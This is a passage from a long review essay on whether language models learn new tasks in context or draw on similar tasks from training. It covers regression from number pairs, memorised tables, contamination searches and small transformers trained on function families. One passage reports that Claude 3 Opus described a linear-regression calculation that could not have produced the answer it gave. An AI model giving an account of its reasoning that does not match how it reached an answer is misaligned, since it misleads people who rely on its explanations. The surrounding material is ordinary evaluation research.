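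Adding one writing sample per author improved the results. Habib and colleagues also cite earlier experiments by Huang and colleagues that supplied writing samples, in which GPT-4 reached an F1 score of 84 per cent, GPT-3.5 reached 31 per cent and an open Mistral model reached 11 per cent. Some of the weaker scores may reflect how researchers question the models. *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues, 2025) uses the probabilities that a model gives to text instead of asking it for an answer. At similar model sizes, this method was much better than prompting at deciding whether two texts share an author. Ordinary pretraining therefore seems to teach models a good deal about writing style, even without training on authorship problems.

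These results barely weaken the original finding that the models used the demonstrations. The models in that experiment were much weaker than Fable 5.2, the messages were far shorter than conference reviews, and swapping the names hardly changed accuracy. Repeating the experiment with a current model would be riskier, because the two correspondents are machine learning researchers, like the 2020 reviewers, and a model that can name such researchers from unpublished reviews might also recognise the correspondents from their messages.

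Using letters as labels would not fully solve this problem. A model that already knew both writers would need only one recognisable message from each to match the letters to the writers, much as it would with "foo" and "bar". Its accuracy should jump after the first few demonstrations and then level off, while a model learning two unfamiliar styles should improve more gradually. A new version of the test should therefore use people with almost no public writing, and first check whether the model can name them without demonstrations.

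Strong attribution without demonstrations also supports Wang and colleagues' objection, since it shows that pretraining can teach a model to connect styles with people. It is weaker evidence about LLaMA 2, and recalling a known author differs from learning a stranger's habits from a few messages, but both tasks draw on knowledge of how writers differ. Choosing unknown correspondents can ensure that a model has to learn the difference between them from the prompt, but authorship problems in general would still not be new to it.

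## Predicting non-linear functions from number pairs

Garg and colleagues' transformers trained on nothing but regression problems, so they are weak evidence about models trained on text. In *From Words to Numbers*, Vacareanu and colleagues gave similar problems to ordinary language models, among them OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Meta's Llama 2. Each prompt contained 50 demonstrations and one query, with all numbers rounded to two decimal places. A query with four inputs looked like this:

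```
Feature 0: 42.54
Feature 1: 851.93
Feature 2: 0.51
Feature 3: 6.26
Output:
```

The demonstrations had the same form, with the outputs filled in. The model was instructed to reply with only its best estimate, and the prompt did not explain where the numbers came from.

The main comparison tested 12 language models on 100 random datasets for each function. Some functions were linear. Of the ten non-linear ones, three are benchmarks that the statistician Jerome Friedman published in 1991, five are formulas that Vacareanu and colleagues devised, and two come from untrained neural networks with random weights. The comparison also included standard statistical methods, fitted to the same 50 pairs with default software settings. Among these were random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, and gradient boosting, which adds trees one at a time, each correcting the errors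 of earlier ones. Others included nearest neighbours, small neural networks and linear regression, with or without squares and products of the inputs.

### What the examples have to reveal

The query above comes from a function known as Friedman #2:

```
y = √( x₁² + (x₂·x₃ − 1/(x₂·x₄))² )
```

The four inputs range from 0 to 100, from about 126 to 1,759, from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 11. For this query, x₂·x₃ is 851.93 × 0.51 = 434.48, and the fraction is only 0.0002. The formula therefore gives √(42.54² + 434.48²) = 436.56. (The recorded answer is 434.54, apparently because the program computed it before rounding the inputs.)

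The model has to work from pairs alone. These made-up demonstrations fit the formula:

| x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 5 | 500.40 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 0.8 | 5 | 800.25 |
| 20 | 500 | 0.5 | 5 | 250.80 |
| 20 | 500 | 0.8 | 5 | 400.50 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 10 | 500.40 |
| 90 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 5 | 508.04 |
| 90 | 1,000 | 0.05 | 5 | 102.96 |

Raising x₃ from 0.5 to 0.8 adds about 300 to the output when x₂ is 1,000, but only 150 when x₂ is 500. No fixed weight on x₃ can produce both results, so the model has to infer that x₂ and x₃ are multiplied. Doubling x₄ doesn't visibly change the output, and x₁ has much effect only when the product of x₂ and x₃ is small. In the real prompts, all four inputs change at once, which makes these effects harder to separate.

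Despite its complicated formula, the function is mostly x₂ times x₃. By a rough calculation, always answering with the average output would miss by about 300, and multiplying x₂ by x₃ would miss by 8 or 9. Even the exact formula would leave an average error of a little over 2 because of rounding. Claude 3 Opus had an average error of 6.4, the smaller Claude 3 Sonnet 5.4, and GPT-4 32.8. The Claude models had evidently learned that the output is close to x₂ times x₃, while GPT-4's approximation was much coarser.

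When it wasn't told to give only a number, Claude 3 Opus sometimes added an explanation. For the query above, it described a linear regression and wrote out a sum that comes to more than 3,600, but gave the result as 436.60, so it can't have reached that answer by the method it described. The answer is within 0.04 of what the formula gives for the rounded inputs. A single match this close could be a coincidence, but a model that had learned the formula would also produce it.

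### How the models compared

Claude 3 Opus had an average error of 0.14 on a linear function with three inputs, only one of which affected the output. The error was 0.12 for linear regression, 2.26 for GPT-4, 2.58 for gradient boosting and 5.32 for random forests. Across all the functions, Vacareanu and colleagues ranked more than 40 methods by error. The table gives average ranks, where 1 is best.

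| Functions | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | Gradient boosting | Random forest | Regression with squares and products |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (6) | 7.7 | 12.8 | 24.8 | 31.5 | 2.5 |
| Friedman (3) | 4.0 | 11.3 | 8.7 | 14.3 | 3.0 |
| New formulas (5) | 7.2 | 11.4 | 9.6 | 17.2 | 16.0 |
| Random networks (2) | 17.0 | 22.5 | 8.5 | 17.0 | 8.0 |

Claude 3 Opus did better than gradient boosting on everything except the random networks. GPT-4 did slightly worse than gradient boosting on the non-linear formulas, and Llama 2 did much worse. Ranks don't show how large the differences were, and tuning the regression methods would probably have improved their results. Still, language models with no special training in regression were competitive with methods designed for it.

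GPT-4 also kept improving as the number of demonstrations rose from 20 to 500. Across five functions, it beat random forests in 92 per cent of comparisons and gradient boosting in 51 per cent.

### Public formulas and new ones

A program generated new numbers for every prompt, so the models could not have memorised the answers. The remaining contamination objection is that they may have seen the formulas in pretraining. Friedman's have been public since 1991, and a model might recognise Friedman #2 from the unusual ranges of its four inputs, without using the outputs. That would be task recognition, because the formula would come from pretraining.

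Vacareanu and colleagues tried naming the function in the prompt, reasoning that a model that had seen it before would then do better. Claude 3 Opus's error on Friedman #2 fell from 6.4 to 5.4, while GPT-4's rose from 32.8 to 39.1. None of the nine comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. This is only limited evidence against contamination, since a model that already recognised the function would gain nothing from its name. They also tested Falcon 40B, whose training text is public, but it could not take prompts long enough for most of the functions, and they did not report searching that text for similar problems. They acknowledge that their checks cannot rule out contamination.

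Their new formulas are a better control, because the exact formula is unlikely to have been in the training data. One of them is a rising line with waves in it:

```
y = x + 10·sin(5πx/100) + 10·cos(6πx/100)        (x from 0 to 100)
```

Eight of the ten best methods on this function were language models. In *Learning vs Retrieval*, Nafar, Venable and Kordjamshidi (2024) are unconvinced because common expressions closely approximate some of the new formulas, and they treat this function as nearly a straight line. That judgment is too harsh, since the output is 16.9 at x = 10 and falls to 11.9 at x = 20, where the best-fitting line for one of the data sets gives 22.3.

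The objection is stronger for another of the new formulas, a variation on Friedman #2 with different powers. Over the ranges used, it is close to (x₂·x₃) raised to the power 1.5, so it again depends almost entirely on a product of two inputs. More generally, textbooks and tables of values are full of powers, products and waves. A model that has learned to expect such functions can treat a new combination as a member of a familiar family and use the demonstrations to work out which one it is.

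*Elicitation Matters* (Lei and Cooper, 2026) provides direct evidence that models know such families. It gave several models, including GPT-4o, too few points to determine a curve. Naming the correct family in the prompt, such as quadratic or Gaussian, improved the predictions, while naming a wrong one made them worse. The random networks provide weaker evidence, since there were only two of them. No familiar formula describes these functions, and Claude 3 Opus lost its lead over gradient boosting on them. Wang and colleagues could control the family by training their own transformers, but nobody can do this for Claude 3 or GPT-4, which are already trained.

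### Predicting from nearby examples

A model could also predict well without any formula, by relying on demonstrations whose inputs resemble the query. *Understanding Emergent In-Context Learning from a Kernel Regression Perspective* (2023) explores the hypothesis that language models use kernel regression, which averages the demonstrated outputs and gives closer inputs more weight:

```
prediction = Σ K(x, xᵢ)·yᵢ / Σ K(x, xᵢ)
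```

K(x, xᵢ) measures the similarity between the query x and the demonstrated input xᵢ. Suppose a prompt for the wavy line includes 30 → 28.09 and 33 → 34.07, and the query is 31.34, whose correct answer is 30.86. Copying the output of the nearer input gives 28.09. Averaging the two outputs, with more weight on the one whose input is closer to the query, gives 30.76. Claude 3 Opus answered 30.91, but the average is nearly as accurate and involves no sines or cosines. With 50 demonstrations spread between 0 and 100, most queries have close neighbours.

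To test this explanation, Vacareanu and colleagues compared the language models with 70 versions of nearest-neighbour prediction, which varied the number of neighbours, the weighting and the measure of distance. Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet beat all 70 on every function in that comparison. (In the main results, some nearest-neighbour methods beat Claude 3 Opus on the random networks.)

But none of the 70 versions put the inputs on a common scale. In Friedman #2, x₂ spans more than 1,600 units and x₃ only one, so these methods almost ignore x₃ when choosing neighbours, although it matters about as much as x₂. The language models also did better than these methods on the wavy line, where scale is not a problem because there is only one input. They were therefore doing something better than simple averaging, but drawing a smooth curve through the points would be too.

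### Real data and memorised tables

Tests on real data add another difficulty, because the table may be in the training text. Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024), in *Elephants Never Forget*, found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had memorised several popular tables, and that GPT-4 could reproduce all of Iris, a set of flower measurements. They then tested how this affects scores on classification tasks, such as predicting who survived the sinking of the *Titanic*, by giving the models 20 demonstrations from a table in several formats.

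| Format | GPT-4 on *Titanic* passengers (memorised) | GPT-4 on a 2022 income survey (no sign of memorisation) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96% | 78% |
| Small changes to digits and identifiers | 82% | 78% |
| Columns and categories reworded | 80% | 77% |
| No column names, numbers rescaled | 65% | 57% |

Small changes that leave the task essentially the same lowered accuracy by 14 points on the memorised table and did not lower it on the other. Accuracy dropped steeply on both tables when the column names and natural units were removed, which means that much of GPT-4's success on the unfamiliar table came from general knowledge about income. Such tests can also miss contamination. *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues, 2025) used multiple-choice questions and found signs of contamination in four of eight public tables, including some that tests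 of verbatim recall had missed.

Nafar and colleagues tried to separate models' prior knowledge from their learning from examples in regression tasks. They used three real datasets, covering Indian students' chances of admission to graduate school, American medical insurance costs and used car prices. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 received 10, 30 or 100 examples with up to three inputs each. Some prompts named the inputs, some called them "Feature 1" and so on, and some kept the names but replaced the outputs with random numbers. Another prompt gave the names but no examples.

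Predictions were worst when the outputs in the pairs were random, and they got worse as more of these pairs were added, so the models were using the pairs. Models predicted better from unnamed inputs with correct outputs than from names without demonstrations. Names helped most with 10 demonstrations, and their advantage had largely disappeared by 100. Nafar and colleagues conclude that in-context learning lies on a spectrum between retrieving knowledge and learning from examples, and that the prompt can change how much a model relies on each.

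They also suspect that models recognise some of these tables from the numbers alone. When the inputs were unnamed, adding a second or third one often helped GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 more than its statistical importance would suggest. The exception was the admissions table, which they consider the least likely to be in the training data. This is weak evidence, because they measured importance with a random forest, and a language model may use the inputs differently. The concern also doesn't apply to freshly generated numbers, where there are no stored rows to recognise.

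### Newer models

*In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (Akata, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) used random functions drawn from Gaussian processes instead of formulas. Gaussian processes make outputs similar when inputs are close and let the experimenter set how smooth the curve is. Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion weights were each given up to 49 demonstrations with one to four inputs. As demonstrations accumulated, the models' errors generally approached those of Gaussian process regression, the natural standard for such functions. The two larger models did better than the smallest.

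The Qwen3 models also had much lower errors than copying the nearest output would give, but this is a weak baseline. With the paper's settings, the noise varies as much as the function itself, so copying a noisy neighbour is no better on average than always answering zero. It is more informative that the models' errors approached those of Gaussian process regression. The models could not have done this by recalling formulas, because these functions have none. But Gaussian process regression predicts with a weighted sum of the demonstrated outputs, so a model could match it by smoothing between examples. Each function was a new task instance, but it came from the very broad and familiar family of curves in which nearby inputs have similar outputs.

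Claude Opus 4.6 also seems to rely on nearby examples when there are few input variables. Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026), in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, gave it 60 labelled points in a plane and asked it to classify a grid of new points without tools. Its answers agreed with those of simple distance-based methods on up to about 92 per cent of the grid. They then replaced the columns of 31 benchmark datasets with varying numbers of random mixtures of those columns. Claude was the only one of nine methods whose accuracy fell as columns were added, and with 16 or more it usually did no better than always guessing the most common class. Bordt and colleagues had seen a similar decline in GPT-4 on artificial problems.

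Classification in many dimensions differs from regression with four inputs, but the decline is evidence against the models having a learning procedure that works on any mapping. Results were also unimpressive in a practical regression test. In *Language Models Meet Vibration Testing for LEO Constellation Satellites* (2026), DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen-plus predicted how strongly satellite parts would vibrate in a high-level test from their response in a low-level one. Neither model differed significantly from linear extrapolation, though the comparison covered only 26 measurement channels in one direction and 29 in the other. The strongest models of late 2026, which do not include Claude Opus 4.6, could do better on all of these tasks.

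### Outside the demonstrated range

None of these experiments shows that a model's predictions for a newly learned function hold outside the range of the demonstrated inputs. Vacareanu et al. and Akata et al. both drew queries from the same ranges as their demonstrations, so their results show only how well models predict values between known points.

Suppose the demonstrations for the wavy line cover 0 to 100 and the query is 130. The formula gives 148.1, the fitted straight line gives 129.0, and a model that relied on the nearest outputs would answer about 110. The highest and lowest of these answers differ by almost 40, while at x = 31.34 the methods are hard to tell apart.

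Models can continue a pattern. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026) presents evidence that Llama computes the differences between successive numbers in a sequence, stores them and reuses them to predict the next number. This method would extend a straight line, but not necessarily a function learned from scattered pairs. Lei and Cooper found that models' predictions could follow a steady trend for inputs as large as 10,000, far outside the study's main range of −5 to 5. Such trends appeared even when prompts contained no demonstrations, so they came from the models' training.

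A correct answer at x = 130 would be strong evidence that a model had recovered the wavy function, or at least its form. A wrong answer would be harder to interpret, because many smooth curves pass through the same 50 points but differ beyond them.

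## Similar tasks in the training data, and how to look for them

The strength of the task contamination objection to the three experiments depends on what the training data contained. The private messages are an example.

| In the training data | For the private messages, this would mean | Claim it undermines |
|---|---|---|
| The test items with their answers | The same messages with the senders' names | That the model can handle even fresh inputs |
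| Other examples of the same task | Other signed messages between the same two people | That the model learned this mapping from the prompt |
| Other tasks of the same family | Chat logs from other pairs of people | That the task came from a new task distribution |
| Text that trains the skill involved | Any text in which earlier phrases help to predict later ones | Neither claim about new tasks |

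Text that merely trains the skill explains where the ability came from, but every ability comes from training.

### Datasets older and newer than the model

*Task Contamination* (Li and Flanigan, 2023) looked for examples of the same task in the training data of 12 models. Five were from OpenAI's GPT-3 series, and seven were open models with 6 to 7 billion weights. Li and Flanigan reasoned that a dataset published after a developer collected a model's training data is unlikely to be in it. They paired each model with 16 classification datasets, and the dataset was older than the training data in 136 of the 192 pairs and newer in 56.

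For each pair, they checked whether the model scored higher than always giving the most common label would. Models did so more often on the older datasets, both with and without demonstrations, and the difference was significant at the 99 per cent level. Models fine-tuned on each dataset did about equally well on old and new ones, which suggests that the newer datasets were not simply harder. This is only a partial check, since a task can be easy to learn from thousands of examples and still be hard to do from a prompt.

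Li and Flanigan also looked for direct evidence by searching training data for phrases such as "classify the sentiment". They searched the small public datasets used to train Alpaca and Vicuna, which are versions of LLaMA with further training. Alpaca's data contained 8 examples of sentiment classification, and it scored 14.6 points higher than LLaMA on film reviews. Vicuna's data contained 33 examples of entailment, and it scored 10.6 points higher than LLaMA on one entailment dataset. But Alpaca also gained 24.2 points on a dataset for which the search found no examples, so the examples may not explain the gains.

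Another test was to ask each model to produce training examples for a task. Two of the GPT-3 models could do this for all nine datasets published before 2021. The method missed the sentiment examples in Alpaca's data, so a model that fails to produce examples may still have seen some.

In 51 pairs, the dataset was newer and the model produced no examples of the task. The model did significantly better than always guessing the most common label in only one of these pairs. Li and Flanigan conclude that models rarely succeed at classification when contamination is impossible.

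There are three reasons to doubt this conclusion. First, 31 of the 51 pairs involve models without instruction tuning, which could not follow a request for examples even if their training data contained some. Second, some models seem to have failed to give valid labels. On one set of news sentences, always choosing the most common label would score 50.7 per cent, but three of the four models in this group scored under 5 per cent without demonstrations. Third, a model that understands a task can probably invent examples of it, so leaving out models that produced examples may also leave out successes. Three GPT-3 models produced examples for a newer dataset about monetary policy, and their best scores on it were between 61.5 and 63.5 per cent, against 49.4 for the most common label. Li and Flanigan suspect a leak, because the dataset's creators had tried it on GPT-3 models before publishing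 it, but the results are also consistent with the models having invented the examples.

Their study is therefore good evidence that old benchmarks overstate what models learn from a prompt, but weak evidence that models cannot do uncontaminated tasks. Contamination is also a concern for the "foo" and "bar" experiments, which used standard datasets of reviews and sentence pairs, though labelled examples in the training data could not have taught a model the new names.

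### Text that trains the skill

Ordinary prose contains few lists of inputs and labels, but it often contains phrases with a similar pattern. *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) defines a parallel structure as two phrases in the same stretch of text that follow the same distribution. It gives the example of a medical text that mentions "mortality rates again in 2015" and then "Infant mortality in 2013".

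To find these pairs, they trained a small GPT-2 model on the earlier phrase for one step of gradient descent and measured how much this improved its prediction of the last word of the later phrase:

```
strength = log P(last word | its context), after the step
         − log P(last word | its context), before the step
```

If the step raised the probability of "2013" from 0.02 to 0.03, the strength would be log 1.5, or about 0.41. In practice, the researchers saved time by training on many earlier phrases at once. In the strongest pairs, they replaced the last word of the later phrase with a random one. They then continued training four GPT-2 models, with 117 million to 1.6 billion weights, on the altered text. For comparison, they trained other copies on text with the same number of random replacements in random places.

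Chen and colleagues tested the models on nine simple tasks, such as changing the tense of a verb or recognising palindromes, with 64 to 128 demonstrations. Disrupting the parallel structures reduced the models' advantage over guessing by an average of 51.1 per cent, while random replacements reduced it by 1.5 per cent. The loss from disruption shrank with model size, from about 71 per cent in the smallest model to 38 per cent in the largest. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on the same tasks, the two kinds of altered text led to nearly equal accuracy. The disruption had therefore mainly reduced the models' ability to learn the tasks from a prompt, and they could still learn them by updating their weights.

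Exact repetitions are one type of parallel structure. When Chen and colleagues left these intact and disrupted only the other types, the average loss was still 37.9 per cent. The loss on copying the input was 81.8 per cent, even though the text still contained every repetition. This suggests that training on one type of pattern helps with others.

The experiment does not show that a model trained from the start without parallel structures would fail to develop in-context learning. Replacing a word that the pattern predicts with a random one teaches the model that earlier patterns are unreliable, which is a stronger intervention than leaving the pattern out. The models were also very small. Still, the results are good evidence that text that doesn't look like a prompt can prepare a model for prompts. They also make the training distribution harder to define, because if every type of parallel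 structure is a small task, pretraining covers a huge number of tasks that nobody has listed.

### Patterns made of random words

*Illusion or Algorithm?* (Niu, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) uses tasks built from random sequences of words and word fragments, which could not have been in any training text. It mainly tests the Pythia models, a family of open models with 14 million to 12 billion weights. Pythia's developers saved copies of the models throughout training, so Niu and colleagues could follow each ability as it developed. The paper also tests several Llama models, and uses 1,000 examples of each task.

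| Task | Pythia, 12 billion weights | Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Continue a ten-word sequence that appeared earlier | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| The same, with ten extra random words inserted each time | 70.7% | 93.7% |
| Copy the first of four words | 77.8% | 87.8% |
| Copy the second of four words | 22.4% | 40.0% |
| Copy the last of four words | 90.1% | 99.1% |
| Give the label for whichever of two marker words appears | 99.4% | 100.0% |
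| The same, with ten distracting words | 66.9% | 71.8% |

Two further tasks needed knowledge from pretraining: translating single words, and answering questions about countries whose capitals the prompt had swapped.

Every Pythia model with at least 410 million weights was nearly perfect at continuing a repeated sequence. The sequences were random, so the models could not have memorised the continuations. But Pythia learned essentially nothing from demonstrations of another very simple rule, picking the second of four words. It did essentially no better than choosing a word at random, which would be right 25 per cent of the time.

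Performance also depended on how common the word fragments were. Niu and colleagues estimated how common each fragment was from its position in the model's vocabulary list, where common fragments tend to come first. In the largest Pythia model, the correlation between position and accuracy at continuing sequences was −0.76, meaning accuracy was lower for rarer fragments. The accuracy gap between common and rare fragments narrowed early in training, then stayed roughly constant from about step 20,000 to the end at step 143,000. The gap was similar in models of different sizes. Niu and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is neither pure memorisation nor a symbolic algorithm that works equally well on any symbols.

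The first half of that conclusion is well supported, but it rules out only memory of the test items and their particular sequences. Ordinary text constantly repeats names, quotations and lines of code, so models get a lot of practice in continuing repeated sequences during training. The evidence on rare fragments may also mean that a model has a general copying procedure but makes mistakes with fragments it saw too rarely to represent well. Those mistakes would then come from unfamiliar inputs rather than unfamiliar rules.

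### Searching a corpus for shared wording

If a developer publishes the training text, researchers can search it for the test items. The usual method looks for overlapping runs of words, called n-grams, where n is the number of words or fragments in each run. *MixtureVitae* (2025) describes a typical procedure:

1. Convert the text to lower case, split it into words and drop very common ones.
2. Cut each test item into every possible run of 13 consecutive words, and discard runs that also occur in the benchmark's own training examples.
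3. Scan the training text for any of the remaining runs.

A 20-word item contains eight 13-word runs. The eighth to thirteenth words occur in all eight runs, so changing any one of these six words hides the item from the search. Searching for shorter runs finds more altered copies but also more harmless phrases. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that studies with different settings are not directly comparable.

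The method is still standard. The developers of the *K2-Horizon* (2026) models searched all their training data for 8-grams from 208 benchmarks and found matches in at most 0.026 per cent of documents in any part of the data. They acknowledge that the search cannot find translated or paraphrased items. It can also miss the same problem with different numbers, such as "Alice has 8 pens" instead of "Alice has 5 pens". *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) searches for approximate matches to try to catch these changes.

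In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) measured how much these searches miss. They looked for semantic duplicates, which are training items worded differently from a test item but so similar that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. They searched all of the post-training data for Olmo 3, an open language model, and 1 per cent of its pretraining data. A program found the passages closest in meaning to each test item, and another language model judged whether they were duplicates. Every problem in MBPP, a set of basic programming exercises, had at least one duplicate, as did 76 per cent of the CodeForces problems, which are harder.

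No standard filter removed more than 6.5 per cent of the duplicates. Olmo 3's own filter removed 5.8 per cent for CodeForces and 0.1 per cent for MBPP. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes this filter as giving more weight to rarer word sequences.

These searches are even worse at finding other tasks of the same family. *Tmax* (2026) describes a training set for AI agents that work through a computer's command line. None of its task descriptions shares a 13-gram with those in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for the same sort of work. The search correctly found no copied descriptions, but the training set exists to give models practice at such tasks. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) goes further than most by deleting every overlapping row from a corpus and retraining a model from scratch. This removes copied test items but leaves similar tasks in place.

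An empty search result is therefore evidence only that the wording is absent from the training data. For the three experiments, it is also hard to know what to search for, because a relevant document could contain any table with arbitrary codes for its categories, any chat log with names, or any column of numbers computed from another.

### Post-training data and closed models

Outsiders cannot search the training data of most commercial models. They can test the model itself for signs of memorization, but these tests are weak when an item was rare in training. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) evaluated several detectors on models whose training text contained test items inserted a known number of times. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the detectors scored between 0.52 and 0.56 for items inserted once, and at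 least 0.96 for items inserted 64 or 256 times. A similar task in different words would presumably be harder to detect than an exact copy.

Post-training data are a particular problem because they often consist of questions with answers, so they resemble tests more than web pages do. Olmo 3's developers publish their data, yet Spiesberger and colleagues found that the data for its reinforcement learning (training by reward) contained exact copies of at least 49.5 per cent of the test items in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. The developers have since corrected this. Developers of closed models may also generate reworded versions of problems on a large scale, which would add semantic duplicates.

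Training can prepare a model for a test without including any of the test's items. Symbol tuning, described earlier, trains a model on tasks with arbitrary labels, the same kind of problem as the "foo" and "bar" tests. Outsiders cannot tell whether a commercial model has had this training. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this kind of preparation "training on the test task". They do not consider it malpractice, but they show that it distorts comparisons between models. After they adjusted for it, abilities that had seemed to emerge suddenly in larger models mostly no longer did.

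### When any resemblance counts

Defenders of task learning can reply that the objection is impossible to refute in its loosest form, because every prompt has something in common with the training data, if only its language or the use of examples. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) raises the question of how to define a change of distribution for a model pretrained on so much data. Partly because of this problem, *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) began with a small model trained only on simple stories without typing errors, so that misspelled words would certainly be new to it.

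If any resemblance to the training data counts as contamination, no success could be evidence of learning a new task, and the contamination objection gives no way to predict which tasks a model will fail. Calling a task new whenever some detail is new has the same fault, because almost any success can then count as task learning.

The objection that training included similar tasks can be tested if a critic names the family of tasks that training covered and predicts what should happen outside it. For example, if language models predict number pairs well because they know common formulas, they should do worse on equally smooth functions that have no familiar formula. The evidence on this is mixed. Claude 3 Opus lost its lead on random neural networks, but the Qwen3 models came close to the standard method on random smooth curves.

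Experiments can also measure which kinds of similarity matter. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the items in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems told as stories. Accuracy rose from 66 per cent to between 86 and 88 per cent, on both the half they had reworded and the half they hadn't. Training on the same kind of task therefore helped as much as training on reworded test items, but training on the texts with the most similar content that weren't duplicates barely changed accuracy. The effect varied between tasks. Reworded logic puzzles hardly helped or even lowered scores, while reworded programming exercises also raised scores on a second programming benchmark, from 55.3 to 67.0 per cent.

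Researchers still disagree about what to call such gains. Wei and colleagues, in their work on inserted test items, assume that any benefit to other items is part of generalisation and needs no correction. Spiesberger and colleagues call it shallow generalisation if it does not extend to related benchmarks. The first convention suits the question of whether a model can handle a new task instance, since practice on the same family of tasks is allowed. A gain would show that the model can handle a new task distribution only if it reached tasks outside the family the model had practised.

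## Models trained on known tasks and tested outside them

Training a small transformer from scratch avoids the contamination problem. A short program generates all its prompts, so researchers can choose test tasks that are certain to be inside or outside its training distribution. Most of these experiments use the set-up of Garg and colleagues, in which a network predicts a function's output for a new input from numerical input-output pairs. They can show whether a transformer can go beyond its training tasks and what kind of training that takes, but not what a language model's training text contains.

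### How many training tasks are enough

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained each network on a fixed list of linear functions of eight numbers. They drew the functions from a normal distribution and reused them throughout training with fresh inputs and noisy labels, giving up to 16 input-label pairs per prompt. They then tested the networks on new functions from the same distribution.

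They compared the networks with two ideal predictors. One knows only the list. It averages the weight vectors on the list, and the share of each vector wᵢ depends on how well it fits the pairs in the prompt:

```
share of wᵢ  ∝  exp( − Σ (yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)² / 2σ² )
```

Here σ² is the noise variance. This is the Bayesian predictor with a uniform prior over the list, and no predictor does better on the training prompts. The other predictor is ridge regression, which is optimal for functions drawn from the whole normal distribution.

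With lists of up to about 64 functions, the networks matched the first predictor and did badly on new functions. With longer lists, they outperformed the first predictor on new functions and eventually did almost as well as ridge regression.

Extra training on a list of the same length had a more surprising effect. For shorter lists, it brought the network closer to the list-based predictor, as expected. But above a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ functions (16,384 and 32,768), it brought the network closer to ridge regression, although the list-based predictor would have had a lower training error. In a standard run, a network with a list of 32,768 was trained on each function about 3,900 times, so it had plenty of opportunity to learn the list.

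Raventós and colleagues tested whether the result could be explained by the network storing the functions too imprecisely to tell them apart. The networks did better than a predictor that blurred each vector on the list into a small cloud, even with the amount of blur that worked best on new functions. The threshold rose only from about 2¹⁴ to 2¹⁶ as the number of inputs went from 8 to 32, whereas the number of vectors needed to cover the space closely grows exponentially with the number of inputs. A smaller network had a lower threshold, between 2¹¹ and 2¹². Weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small during training, also lowered the threshold but made predictions worse.

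These results weaken the Bayesian argument for the selection view, because a network trained on enough functions can behave as if its prior included functions absent from its training data.

Wang and colleagues object that the list and the test functions come from the same normal distribution, so the only shift is that a finite list covers the distribution imperfectly. This objection is fair, because if the training distribution means the process that generated the list, the test functions were new task instances rather than the "fundamentally new tasks" that Raventós and colleagues call them. Wang and colleagues also say that their own work refutes the finding, because training on up to a million linear functions did not help their networks with non-linear ones. This claim is too strong, since Raventós and colleagues tested only whether a network trained on many linear functions can learn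 other linear functions.

### Outside the trained mixture

Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, trained networks on mixtures of function families. In one mixture, half of the prompts used linear functions of 20 inputs and half used linear functions in which only two of the 20 inputs mattered. The network was almost as good on each family as a network trained on that family alone. It had learned to identify the family from the prompt, and needed very few extra examples to do so.

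They then trained a network on two families of single-input functions, straight lines and cosine waves. It handled each family well. When the examples came from a line and a wave added together, it did reasonably well if one of the two dominated, but its predictions became erratic if both contributed substantially. Given the same points, a network trained only on lines predicted roughly the line of best fit.

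A third test used waves of unusual frequency. The average training frequency was 1, and at most about 100 of the billion training prompts had a frequency below 0.01 or above 5. The networks handled fairly rare frequencies but failed at extreme ones. Very fast waves are hard for any method to identify from scattered points, so this failure is weaker evidence than the failure on sums, where the network had already learned both functions being added.

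### Fitting the training family to new data

Wang and colleagues examined what a network does when the test function comes from outside its training family. They trained three transformers with the GPT-2 design, each on one family of functions of 20 inputs:

- linear functions, y = w·x
- quadratic functions, which square each input before weighting it
- ReLU networks, which are two-layer neural networks whose hidden units output zero whenever their input is negative

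They tested each transformer on all three families. For comparison, they fitted an ordinary model from each family to the pairs in the prompt by gradient descent. Each transformer reached an error near zero on its own family. On the other families, given enough examples, its error approached that of the ordinary model from its training family. For instance, the transformer trained on linear functions did about as well on quadratic functions as linear regression.

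Even the best linear rule does very badly on the quadratic family, because an input and its negative always have the same label. Tilting the rule in any direction helps on one side of zero and hurts equally on the other. The best linear rule therefore has weights of zero, and more examples cannot improve on it.

The shape of the error curves is more specific evidence than similar errors, which two methods can have without making similar predictions, especially when both do little better than answering zero. On unfamiliar families, the error of the transformers trained on linear and quadratic functions peaked at exactly 20 examples. A linear rule with 20 weights can fit 20 examples perfectly even if the labels follow some other rule, but the weights it needs are then often huge and useless for the next input. With more examples, it can no longer fit them all exactly, and the weights become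 more stable. Wang and colleagues call this pattern unique to linear regression. Other models can show it too, but fitting 20 weights would produce a peak at 20.

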